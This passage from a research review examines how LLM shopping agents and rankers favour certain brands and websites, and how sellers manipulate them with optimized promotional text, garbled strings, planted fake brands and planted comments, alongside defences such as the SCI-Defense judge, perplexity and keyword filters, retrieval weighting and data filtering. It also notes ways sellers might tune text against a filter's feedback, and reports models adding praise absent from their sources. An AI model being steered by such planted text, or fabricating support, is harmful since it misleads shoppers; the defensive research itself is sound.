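In a second experiment, the researchers took two equally suitable items, one from a website the models preferred and one from a website they avoided, and swapped their web addresses. Each item appeared under both addresses and in both positions, so neither address could benefit from an item's text or position. For products, the models chose an item 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it had the preferred address. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, chose the item with the preferred address 63.5% of the time and the other item 36.5%, a gap of 27 points.

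The swap probably had a larger effect than hiding the addresses because the agent had to choose exactly one of two items. When two products are otherwise equal, even a slight preference for a website can settle the choice. In a longer list where the agent may select several results, it can choose both products.

This is convincing evidence that the web address affects the choice. But it has the same limit as a name swap, since a buyer who trusts Walmart's delivery would also change their mind if the label changed. If that trust is justified, the experiment's false label caused the mistake, not faulty reasoning by the buyer.

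### Filling in a missing price

The agents' written reasoning suggests one way a website's name affects their choice. A user wanted children's Star Wars clothing for under $50, and neither of two search results gave a price. The agent chose Walmart's result over eBay's partly because it expected Walmart to be cheap.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation on five models, again using pairs of equally suitable products. In one version, they added the same acceptable price to both listings. In two others, they left the listings unchanged and edited the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. They told the model in one that the web address had no relation to the price, and in the other that the avoided retailer usually sold cheap products. The table shows how often each model selected the preferred website's product.

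| Model | No change | Same price added | Told that address and price are unrelated | Told that the other retailer is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price weakened the preference in every model, which supports the idea that the models partly used the website's name to infer the missing price. This accounts for a large part of the preference in Tulu and Llama 3.1 but very little in Qwen and GPT-5.4 nano. Even with equal prices, all five models chose the preferred website's product most of the time. They may have been inferring other missing facts, such as delivery and returns, or responding to something in the listings.

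Telling the models that address and price were unrelated had almost no effect. The models may not have applied the instruction, or their preference may have had little to do with price. Khan and colleagues also found that simple instructions often failed to remove source preferences.

The instruction about the cheap retailer worked much better, but this does not show that the original preference came from beliefs about price. The instruction gave the model a new reason to choose that retailer, which could outweigh the original preference whatever its cause. It could also make the advice worse if the retailer is not cheap.

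Guessing a price from a shop's name can be reasonable when the price is unavailable, as it was for these agents. It is harder to justify when an agent can open the page and check the price. If a model keeps the same preference after it has all the facts that the name might predict, the preference is much more likely to be a bias. An experiment could measure how much of the preference each fact explains by adding delivery times, refund terms and reliability records one at a time.

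### Checking preferences against outcomes

All these tests measure how a model chooses. Judging whether its preferences are sound also requires information about how the products and shops perform, from a source the seller does not control.

Song and colleagues found that a shopping website's preference score correlated with how well its products met requests on average. This is the closest existing evidence, and it gives the reputation view some support, although the correlation fell from 0.82 across each model's ten most common websites to 0.58 across the top 30. The judging model also rated suitability from titles and extracts, so a website could score well by writing fuller listings. The correlation does not show whether the goods worked or arrived on time.

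Independent laboratory tests would be better evidence of quality. If a tester buys a drill anonymously and measures its battery life, the result does not depend on the manufacturer's claims. But such tests are expensive, cover only some products, and provide little information about the shops that sell them.

Return rates cover far more purchases than laboratory tests do and reflect problems that a short test can miss. They need careful comparison, because people return clothes that don't fit more often than they return batteries, and a strict refund policy can lower the rate without making customers happier. A fair comparison would use similar products under similar return terms, with data from someone other than the seller.

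For products such as moisturizer, people could judge quality without seeing the brand name. Testers might use creams from plain jars for several weeks and then rate them. Asking people to rate branded product pages would not be enough, because they may favor famous names, as the model does.

Jack and colleagues suggest tracking clicks and sales instead of brand mentions, since real shoppers already phrase their questions in many different ways. This could help a company measure the commercial effect of chatbots, but it could not show that a recommendation was sound, because the recommendation itself brings in clicks and sales.

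Researchers could test this directly by having a model choose between many pairs of products, with the names visible and then hidden, and checking which product buyers kept or testers preferred. If the model chose the better product more often with the names visible, the names would be useful information. If its choices changed but were no better, the preference would be a bias. The researchers could then raise the price of the favoured product, as Buecheler and colleagues did with marketing claims, to see whether the model overvalues the name. Nobody appears to have published such a test on brands or shops.

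## Whether promotional text can be caught before the model ranks

A shop or chatbot operator rarely has independent test results for the products it ranks, but it always has the sellers' text. It can screen that text before the ranker reads it, then delete, rewrite or demote anything that looks manipulative. Honest sellers also write to persuade, so a useful filter must flag a large share of manipulated texts (a high detection rate) and only a small share of honest ones (a low false-positive rate).

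### What each filter reads

A keyword filter looks for promotional words. Nimase and colleagues used a list of 24 words and 54 phrases, including "best" and "top choice". A length filter flags listings above a certain number of characters, because arguing for a product usually takes more words than describing it.

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

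perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the text before it))

Ordinary listings have a perplexity of roughly 30, according to *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), another version of the paper on CORE. A text has that perplexity if the model gives each token a probability of 1/30. CORE's garbled strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000, but its fluent review texts stayed close to the ordinary level. People also caught the fluent texts less often. Twenty annotators flagged about 99% of the strings, 62% of the reasoning texts and 18% of the review texts.

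A short garbled string can also go undetected in a long description. If 490 tokens have a perplexity of 30 and ten have a perplexity of 20,000, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 34. Filters therefore often score about ten tokens at a time and use the highest score.

A language model can also judge whether a listing is written to persuade. It can recognize a sales argument whatever words the seller uses, but this usually takes one model call per listing, and the judgment depends on the model's instructions.

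An operator can also skip detection and paraphrase every listing in neutral language or cut it to a fixed length. In *PACT*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) instead train a news recommender to give a headline and its promotional rewrites the same score, so no filter has to run when someone uses the recommender.

### How SCI-Defense scores persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a judge. Three of its four authors also worked on CORE. One is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that has deployed the filter, so the team is not neutral, although it reports the filter's failures in detail.

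In SCI-Defense, GPT-4o mini reads each listing and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for each of five persuasion devices:

- **Authority:** piling up certifications, awards or expert endorsements
- **Social proof:** inflating customer numbers or claiming that everyone is buying the product
- **Scarcity and urgency:** pressing the buyer to act before stock or time runs out
- **Comparative claims:** running down competitors
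- **Narrative purposiveness:** leading the reader step by step to the conclusion that this is the product to choose

The instructions tell the judge to give low scores to ordinary facts, such as a single safety certificate or a plain star rating. The filter then combines the five scores:

S = the larger of the weighted average and b

b = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise

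Here m is the highest of the five scores, and the filter flags a listing if S is at least 0.55. If one device scores 0.8, b is 0.59, which is enough for a flag even if the other four scores are zero. A score of 0.7 gives only 0.53. A listing that scores 0.5 on all five devices is also not flagged, because its average is 0.5. The highest score determines almost every result. At least one device reached 0.8 in 92.9% of the CORE texts and 0.89% of the honest ones. With the weighted average alone, detection fell to between 4% and 5%.

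One CORE text moved a car engine hose from tenth place to first. It told the story of a buyer who had tried several rival hoses and criticized them by name. The judge gave it 0.9 for narrative purposiveness and 0.8 for comparative claims, so S was 0.65 and the filter flagged it.

SCI-Defense also checks each listing's perplexity and whether the listing exaggerates its relevance, for example by packing in search terms. If any check flags a listing, the system moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, which the seller can contest.

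### Results on CORE's texts

Yu and colleagues ran CORE's loop of drafting, ranking and revising for 480 Amazon product searches and 96 web searches. This produced one reasoning text and one review text per search, 1,152 in total. They set the filter's thresholds on separate data. Without the filter, the promoted item reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 16.5% when it had no added text. CORE's original tests had a higher success rate, but they used other rankers. Here GPT-4o mini ranked the items, and the loop ran for at most five rounds.

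SCI-Defense flagged 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the review texts, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 texts that had lifted an item into the top three. The share of promoted items in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%.

The filter worked much better on product listings than on web pages. It caught 97.5% of the reasoning texts and all the review texts on Amazon listings, but 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the review texts on web passages, probably because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch. The weaker result also matters because shopping chatbots read articles as well as listings.

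The table compares SCI-Defense with simpler filters on the same texts.

| Filter | Reasoning texts flagged | Review texts flagged | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Keyword rules written by Yu and colleagues | 79.2% | 70.5% | 14.2% |
| Keyword patterns from the CORE paper | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% |
| Length above 3,437 characters | 87.2% | 80.2% | 1.1% |
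| Classifier for harmful content | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| SCI-Defense | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.2% |

The length filter did nearly as well as the judge because CORE's texts are so long. The median listing with a CORE text had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for an honest one. But the judge still separated manipulated from honest texts well when Yu and colleagues compared texts of the same length, so it was responding to more than length. In that comparison, the length filter was close to guessing at both ends of the range where the lengths of manipulated and honest texts overlap.

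### What honest sellers lose

Paraphrasing and truncation also stop most of CORE's texts. Yu and colleagues compared both methods with SCI-Defense on 240 texts, 105 of which had moved a product into the top three.

| | Paraphrase every listing | Cut every description to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful promotions blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
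| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 43 of 1,078 | 48 of 1,078 | 6 of 1,078 |
| Average change in an honest listing's rank | 0.68 places | 0.82 places | 0.14 places |

The third row works out at 4.0%, 4.5% and 0.6% of all honest listings, but these percentages understate the harm because most of those listings were never in the top three. The 120 searches had only 360 top-three places in total, so paraphrasing displaced at least 12% of the honest listings that held one, truncation at least 13%, and SCI-Defense about 2%.

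Some of that displacement may be an improvement. If an honest listing held third place because of its lively prose, a neutral paraphrase could let a better product overtake it. The comparison can't show whether this happened, because it measures changes in rank, not how well the products served buyers.

Paraphrasing and truncation also undo the ranking gains from legitimate editing. Yu and colleagues tested rewrites that changed only the style, for instance by making a description easier to understand. Of the 44 such rewrites that reached the top three, paraphrasing knocked 30 out of it and truncation 25, while SCI-Defense removed none.

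When SCI-Defense flags an honest listing, the usual reason seems to be a claim of authority. Leaving out the check for such claims would have cut the false-positive rate from 1.2% to 0.5% without missing any more of CORE's texts. Yu and colleagues kept the check because other kinds of promotional text rely on invented endorsements. Keeping it mainly disadvantages honest sellers who have many genuine certificates and endorsements to mention.

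### Promotional text that passes

Yu and colleagues then tried SCI-Defense on other kinds of promotional text without changing its thresholds. Some were rewrites of an Amazon description, and others were short passages added to one. A language model wrote each in a single attempt, without feedback from the ranker.

| Text | Flagged by SCI-Defense | Product rose in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Added claims of authority | 100% | 19% |
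| Added claims of popularity | 100% | 21% |
| Rewrite with invented quotations | 70% | 13% |
| Added exaggerated specifications | 31% | 19% |
| Added mild mix of several devices | 26% | 22% |
| Added block of repeated search terms | 25% | 37% |
| Rewrite with invented citations | 13% | 13% |
| Rewrite with invented statistics | 3% | 14% |
| Rewrite in a confident tone | 2% | 13% |
| Rewrite stuffed with keywords | 2% | 13% |
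| Added list of every possible use | 1% | 18% |

The filter works well on text that argues openly but poorly on other promotional text. A list of every possible user and setting makes a product look relevant to any request, but it contains none of the five devices. The judge scores invented statistics as weak social proof and a confident tone as mild narrative pressure, both far below the threshold.

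Most of the missed texts had little effect on rankings. The rewrites put products in the top three 7% to 9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the original descriptions. But blocks of search terms raised products more often than any other text in the table, and the filter caught only 3 of the 14 that got a product into the top three.

Simple tools can catch the crudest promotional text. In *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), a count of repeated words perfectly separated heavily keyword-stuffed pages from normal ones. But that check and the others tested did little better than chance on pages padded with boilerplate.

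Paraphrasing and truncation also depend less on the text containing open argument. Of the 51 rewritten products that reached the top three across the table's five kinds of rewrite, paraphrasing blocked 35, truncation 30 and SCI-Defense only 10. An operator therefore has to choose between a precise filter that misses whole categories of text and one that catches more but alters every honest listing.

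Garbled strings are also hard to catch. The judge flagged none of the 1,776 strings released from StealthRank, a method that uses a model's weights to optimize text, because the strings contain no persuasion. The perplexity check caught only 22% of them because its threshold was set on different listings and was far too high for these.

### Why good separation can still leave a poor filter

Nimase and colleagues also tested whether a judge model could detect the 15 promotion methods they had compared for strength. They asked the open model Qwen2.5-14B whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and scored the description by the probability the model gave to "yes".

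The usual measure of such a test is the probability that it scores a random edited text higher than a random original, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.98 on rewrites with quotations, 0.96 on rewrites with statistics, 0.95 on fluent text revised with feedback from the ranker, and 0.90 to 1.00 on strings optimized using model weights. It scored above 0.70 on every method with a normalized rank gain of at least 0.05.

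But a working filter needs a single threshold. Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same share that the keyword list flagged. They then replaced every flagged edit with the original text and measured how much of each method's average gain remained.

| Method | Flagged by the judge | Gain without a filter | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after the keyword list |
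|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text revised with feedback, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Fluent text revised with feedback, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| Rewrite combining all the styles | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite adding quotations | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Rewrite adding statistics | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
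| Summary for language models at the top | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 |

The combined rewrite was hard to catch despite its good average separation score of 0.91. The judge also rated some honest descriptions as suspicious, so the threshold had to be high to avoid flagging them. Only 31% of the rewrites exceeded it, and most of those had not helped their product, so the combined rewrite kept 86% of its gain.

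The two filters also catch different texts. The keyword list flagged 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of those with statistics, while the judge did roughly the reverse. Flagging any text that either filter caught left every rewrite with a gain of 0.046 or less, but it also flagged 10% of the originals. The feedback-revised text written by Qwen still had a gain of 0.081.

How much promotional text a judge catches depends heavily on what it is told to look for. This judge flagged 74% of the rewrites with added statistics, whereas SCI-Defense flagged 3%. This judge's looser false-positive limit explains some of the difference, but it also looks for any text that seems designed to influence a ranking, while SCI-Defense looks for only five specific devices.

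A threshold that works for one shop may not work for another. Nimase and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of honest texts on four of their datasets, then applied it to the fifth. In the worst case, it flagged 43% of the honest texts, or 13 of 30 products.

### A million listings

Even SCI-Defense's low false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones, because most listings are honest. Suppose a shop has a million listings, of which 1% contain manipulative text, and a filter detects 93% of those at a false-positive rate of 1.2%:

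correct flags = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.93 = 9,300

wrong flags = 1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.012 ≈ 11,900

If 1% of the shop's one million listings were manipulative, only 44% of the flagged listings would be manipulative. If 10% were, the shop would flag 93,000 listings correctly and 10,800 wrongly, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. Reaching 90% when only 1% are manipulative would take a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a twelfth of SCI-Defense's. At the 6% rate that Nimase and colleagues used, the shop would flag 59,400 honest listings if 1% of all listings were manipulative.

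The harm from these errors depends on what happens to flagged listings. If they only go to a slower, more careful check, 11,900 mistakes may be acceptable. SCI-Defense instead moves them to the bottom of the ranking, although Yu and colleagues recommend human review. The judge gives nearly identical results when it scores the same text again, so an honest seller's listing would probably be wrongly flagged in search after search.

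However, rewording the judge's instructions can reverse its decision. When Yu and colleagues reworded them, the judge reached the same decision in all five scorings for only 71.7% of 180 texts. Sellers whose texts score near the threshold could therefore lose their place because of the prompt's wording.

### Persuasive but true, plain but false

These filters assess how a text persuades without checking whether it is true. Yu and colleagues chose this approach because a judge given only one listing cannot verify its specifications. A sunscreen listing that cites a real clinical trial, quotes two dermatologists and explains why the product beats a named rival could score high for authority and comparative claims even if every word is accurate. Another listing could overstate its sunscreen's protection factor in a plain table and pass the filter.

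In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) took real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand in some pages with an invented one. With the top three pages altered, 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases, depending on the model. Because the rest of the text was unchanged, a filter that judges style would have almost no basis for distinguishing these pages from the originals.

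In Luo and Chen's tests of other defences, warning the model to be careful about unfamiliar brands raised the rate of fake recommendations by 10.5 percentage points on average and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suggest that the warning makes a model attend more to the invented name. Putting pages from edited publications first and user-written ones last helped all six models tested, but removed only about a sixth of the fake recommendations.

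Two filters that compared sources worked much better. One accepted a brand only if the model could also name it without reading any pages. It removed 95% of the invented brands, but also 68% of the legitimate recommendations. The other accepted a brand only if at least four of the ten pages mentioned it, which removed 90% of the invented brands and 63% of the legitimate recommendations. The first filter would in effect limit recommendations to brands the model already knew, so it would exclude a new moisturizer company even if its product were excellent.

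Researchers also disagree about which texts a filter should stop. SCI-Defense treats a change of style as legitimate and is designed to let it through. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, treat a rewrite as an attack if it is meant to influence the answer, even when it keeps the facts. They point out that statistics, citations and an authoritative tone are also signs of a good, honest page, so a filter that looks for those features would penalize honest pages too.

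One defence used a small model to select the pages a chatbot reads. For each training question, the small model learned to rank the original version of a page, and another relevant page, above the rewritten version. The defence also gave the chatbot written guidance on how to use its sources. The share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, averaged over five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A perplexity filter only reduced it to 50.0%. The defence needed 36 training examples and also worked on four rewriting methods that those examples did not include.

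The defence seems to penalise rewritten pages as well as remove the advantage of rewriting, so that result is less clearly good than it looks. The 50.3% counts every use of the rewritten page, including cases in which the chatbot would have used the original too. Five of the ten pages reached the chatbot for each question, so an unedited page would probably appear in far more than 6.2% of answers. A seller who had honestly tidied up a page could therefore end up worse off than before.

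### Sellers who adapt to the filter

Sellers can change their text once they know what a filter looks for. Yu and colleagues tested a simple version of this by shortening CORE's texts until the whole listing was no longer than an honest one. The length filter then did no better than chance, but the shortened texts reached the top three in only 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51%. SCI-Defense reduced that rate only to between 15% and 19% at its normal threshold, and to between 5% and 14% at a looser threshold that flags 2.5% of honest texts. Sellers can therefore evade the filter if they accept a smaller gain.

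The mild mix of persuasive devices was another attempt at evasion. The model that wrote it was instructed to sound natural and avoid detection, and 74% of its texts went undetected. Evasion is not always this easy. Nimase and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to avoid promotional words when it revised its texts based on feedback, but 44% of the revised texts still contained at least one.

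None of these tests lets a seller repeatedly revise a text using the filter's verdicts. Yu and colleagues leave a full test of that kind to future work, and Nimase and colleagues warn that their detection rates may be optimistic because nobody optimized a text to evade their judge. CORE shows how much feedback from a ranker can help a seller, and feedback from a filter could help in the same way. If a filter missed 10% of drafts, at least one of ten independent drafts would get through 65% of the time, though that draft would still have to persuade the ranker.

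SCI-Defense records which device triggered a flag so that a seller can understand the decision and appeal. This is fairer to honest sellers, but a dishonest seller could use the same explanation to learn what to tone down in the next draft.

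## What changes to training data, retrieval and disclosure could reduce the bias

A persuasion filter screens sellers' text one listing at a time, just before the ranker reads it. Developers can intervene earlier by changing the training corpus, and chatbot operators can change which pages a search returns and how much weight each one gets. Platforms and regulators can penalize deceptive sellers and make them disclose their interest. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures on product recommendations, so the case for them rests mostly on how they work and what they would cost.

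### What quality filters keep

Developers usually clean web text with simple rules and then score the remaining pages with a quality filter. One well-known filter, FineWeb-Edu, is a small model that imitates a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. Another, the DCLM filter, gives higher scores to text that resembles a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Neither filter is designed to detect whether the writer had something to sell.

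Wettig and colleagues measured how each filter changes the mix of page formats. They also trained 512 very small models on random mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two general benchmarks, one of knowledge and one of common sense. The table shows each format's share of the text.

| Page format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM | Best mix for the two benchmarks |
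|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| Lists such as "top 10" articles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Spam and short ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |

Both filters cut the share of product pages by more than half but leave the share of lists almost unchanged. The DCLM filter may keep a "ten best moisturizers" article because it has a heading and a short verdict for each product, much like a chatbot's answer. Sorting pages by format does not help, because a magazine's list and a Shopify list that includes Shopify belong to the same category.

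Filtering can also change the balance between text from sellers and text from buyers. Before filtering, the corpus has about six times as much text from product pages as from user reviews. FineWeb-Edu raises that ratio to roughly 20, while DCLM lowers it to a little over two. So a filter can remove most of the marketing and still increase sellers' share of what the model learns about products. The ratios measure this balance only roughly, since buyers also write in forums and blogs, and the product category includes services such as university courses.

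Some developers have a language model judge each page instead. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a model instructed to remove pure ads, spam and product listings "with no descriptive text", and to keep pages that a reader can learn something from. The model kept 3,495 of 5,000 test pages. Those instructions should exclude a bare price list but keep a product page that explains what ceramides do for dry skin, including the page's claim that its cream works best.

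A developer can also reduce the share of advertising in the training data. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model for business use, describes a classifier that sorts web pages by subject. Most of the open web data that the model's developers sampled was advertising or lifestyle, entertainment and sports news, and the developers reduced the share of advertising and low-value news. This shows that the measure is practical, but not that it changes which brands a model recommends.

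### The cost of removing commercial text

Product pages contain much of the information a shopping assistant needs, including ingredients, dimensions, compatible parts and prices. A model trained without them would depend more on retrieval for basic facts. Even the mix that did best on the two general benchmarks kept product pages at nearly half their original share.

Removal could also hurt small companies more than large ones. A famous moisturizer appears in news reports, magazine articles and forum posts, but most of the text about a new one may be on its maker's site and in shop listings. If a developer removed that text, the model might have no information about the new brand, and the brand popularity bias that Monaco and colleagues measured could get worse. Nobody has tested this, but the risk is a good reason not to delete commercial pages indiscriminately.

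A gentler approach is to filter individual lines rather than whole pages. Henriksson and colleagues labelled text line by line, which would let a developer delete "the only cream you will ever need" and keep the list of ingredients. But labelling every line of a huge corpus with a large model is expensive. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which groups similar documents and has a language model judge a sample from each group. The method keeps the whole group if the sample is nearly all good, discards it if the sample is nearly all bad, and otherwise splits the group and repeats the process. This could work for spam, but it is less suited to product pages, where useful and promotional sentences are often side by side.

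Developers could also keep promotional text in the training data and label each document with its source. Wettig and colleagues cite a study in which adding source information during pretraining improved performance. In principle, a model that always saw a site's address before its text could learn that makers praise their own products more than testers do. This would reduce the bias only if the model used that knowledge when recommending products, and no published study appears to have checked whether it would.

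Changing the mix of page formats is the easiest of these measures to test, because the tools already exist. Wettig and colleagues raised average accuracy on nine general benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6% by changing the mix of topics and formats, but none of the nine concerns recommendations. Their results suggest that general benchmarks are a poor guide for a shopping assistant, since the best mix of formats nearly doubled the share of lists and removed user reviews. A developer could run the same search with a test of brand preferences as the target. The original search trained 512 small models, which took only about 360 hours on a single modern AI chip. Each model had 50 million parameters, and Graf and colleagues found that planted text measurably changed the preferences of models only slightly larger. But the planted preferences mostly faded after fine-tuning, so any promising mix would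 need a second test on a finished chatbot.

### Text that strangers add to other people's pages

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to data pipelines, all aimed at comments planted on sites the planter does not own. They did not test any of these changes.

The first change is to handle comments separately when extracting a page's text, either by dropping them or by filtering them more strictly. This is the most promising of the three because a promotional comment could no longer pass the filters just by appearing under a good article. Dropping all comments would be simple but would lose useful information, since comments are one of the places where buyers report that a product broke. Scoring each comment separately would avoid much of that loss.

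A second option is to flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight. This penalizes the whole page, so a careful independent review on a small blog could lose weight even if nobody has planted anything there.

The third is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and flag the page if new user comments have appeared. Any active discussion gains comments between crawls, so most flags would probably be false alarms. The check would also miss promotional comments already in the first snapshot. It might work better to look for the same claim appearing on many unrelated sites at about the same time.

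Site owners could prevent some planted promotional comments by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a program for running websites, so safer default settings in WordPress could have a wide effect. However, these measures would not affect sellers' own product pages or the articles they sponsor.

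### Weighting pages by who published them

An operator can change retrieval without retraining the model. In the most direct test of source weighting, Luo and Chen planted invented brands in real search results. They then ranked pages by who controls publication, with editorial pages first, commercial pages such as shop listings second, and user-written pages last. The share of answers that recommended the invented brand fell from 50.4% to 42.1% across six open models.

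The order of the pages matters because these models rely heavily on the first one. When Luo and Chen altered a single page and it came first, the two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases. When the altered page came later, the six models recommended the brand in only 1% to 4% of cases. In the original search results, the first page was user-written for 52.4% of the questions.

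The measure might work better in practice than this test suggests. The researchers planted the invented brand in the top three pages regardless of type, so the new order would have moved some of the altered pages up because they were editorial. An outside marketer can post on a forum but usually cannot edit a magazine. If marketers can write only on user-written pages, moving those pages down should remove more of the fake recommendations.

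The same measure could make the bias worse when companies rank their own products. Luo and Chen classify brand-owned sites as editorial because outsiders cannot post on them. Shopify's lists of the best shop software would therefore move to the top, above a forum thread where shop owners compare their experiences. The classification is based on who can tamper with a page, but a shopper also needs to know who profits from it.

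An operator could check for a publisher's commercial interest by comparing the page's publisher with the products on it. If Shopify publishes a list with Shopify in first place, the system could ignore that placing and use the rest of the page with caution, since a company can also leave out its strongest rival. The system could still use the page as a source for Shopify's own prices and features. No published test of such a rule appears to exist. Matching publishers to brands would be easy for a company's own blog but hard for a review site that earns a commission on each sale.

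Counting sources is less reliable when they copy the same material. Suppose an article has a 20% chance of praising a poor cream. Four independent articles would all praise it only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the time. If all four paraphrase the same press release, the chance is still 20%. HouseFresh's complaint about publishers who paraphrase marketing copy suggests that such copying is common. Luo and Chen tested a filter that required four of the ten pages to name a brand, but only against three altered pages, so a marketer who placed the name on four might get past it.

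### Checking claims before repeating them

A ranker that gives weight to evidence should also check that the evidence exists. If a listing cites a clinical trial, the system could search for the trial and ignore the claim if it finds nothing. That would catch invented trials like the one in *Incumbent Advantage*. However, the extra searches would slow down answers, and small companies would get no credit for real tests they haven't published.

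The system could also check that the product exists. Luo and Chen found that rejecting any brand the model could not name from memory also removed most legitimate recommendations. Looking for the brand in a business register or several shops' catalogues would be less drastic, and a real new company could pass. This check would be most useful for products that models know little about. Invented brands succeeded in 56.7% of cases for skincare, compared with 22.8% for phones and computers.

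The model's answer also needs checking, because models add supporting claims that aren't in their sources. When Luo and Chen planted an invented brand of screen protector called Langyu, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended it with praise that appeared in none of the pages, including claims about drop tests and frequent recommendations in technical forums. Comparing each sentence with its cited source would catch such additions. Citations alone don't guarantee support, as shown by a 2023 study of four AI search engines, cited by Martinez, in which only 51.5% of the sentences that needed support were fully supported. Those engines are old, but the study's method would work just as well on current ones.

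Li and colleagues point out that fact-checking doesn't stop a fact-preserving rewrite, because the rewritten page is as accurate as the original. Their defence includes detailed written guidance for the chatbot, which describes signs of manipulation but also gives examples of honest pages with the same features and advice on keeping enough sources to answer the question. They revised the guidance repeatedly by comparing cases where the defence succeeded with cases where it failed.

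That guidance seems more promising than a general warning about unfamiliar brands, which backfired on all six closed models in Luo and Chen's tests and made little difference on average to the six open ones. Together with the retrained page selector, the guidance kept 94% of the chatbot's use of honest evidence while sharply reducing its use of rewritten pages. But the two studies used different kinds of planted text, so it is unclear whether the guidance would also help against invented brands.

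### What Google and OpenAI promise

Google's spam policy covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and may rank violating sites lower or omit them from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), a policy update on 15 May 2026 clarified that existing rules apply to AI answers and added no new rules, although SEOJuice described it as an extension of the policy.

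Several of those rules apply to the promotional text in the experiments, including bans on hidden text, keyword stuffing and publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. A company that publishes 60 lists ranking itself first could violate the last rule if the lists offer readers little value, though that is a matter of judgement. A single useful list would probably be acceptable. Enforcement may partly explain the fall in citations of self-serving lists that Seer Interactive counted.

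Google also acts against sites that host other companies' content mainly so that it benefits from the site's good ranking, such as a medical site with a page about the best casinos. Google allows paid articles that are meant for the publication's own readers. The penalties for hosting prohibited content do not apply to results shown in the European Economic Area, where Google may instead rank the section containing it separately from the rest of the site. Google could therefore treat a paid "best moisturizers" page on a newspaper's site differently in Paris and New York.

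OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads it sells do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that they are labeled "sponsored" and visually separate from the answer. The company began the test in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched ads in five more countries by August. During the test, it has kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

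A label helps readers tell an ad from an answer, but the Mount Sinai study of drug ads found that labeling an ad does not stop it from influencing a model that reads it. Keeping answers independent therefore requires keeping the ad's text out of the model's input, including in later turns of the conversation. An outside auditor could test whether ads affect answers by asking the same questions with ads on and off. The label also covers only what advertisers pay OpenAI to show. If a seller's own list influences the answer, the reader sees at most an ordinary citation.

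### Fake reviews and undisclosed promotion under the law

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and China already bans much of the deceptive text that sellers might use to influence a chatbot. The law applies whether a person or a model reads the text first.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation. It also bans companies from passing off review sites they control as independent. This second ban would cover a moisturizer company that secretly runs a "skincare testing lab" site, but probably not one that ranks itself first on a blog under its own name. Before the rule, the Commission had less power to punish companies. Its 2020 settlement with the skincare company Sunday Riley, which it had accused of having staff post fake reviews on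 Sephora's site, included no fine. In December 2025, the Commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule.

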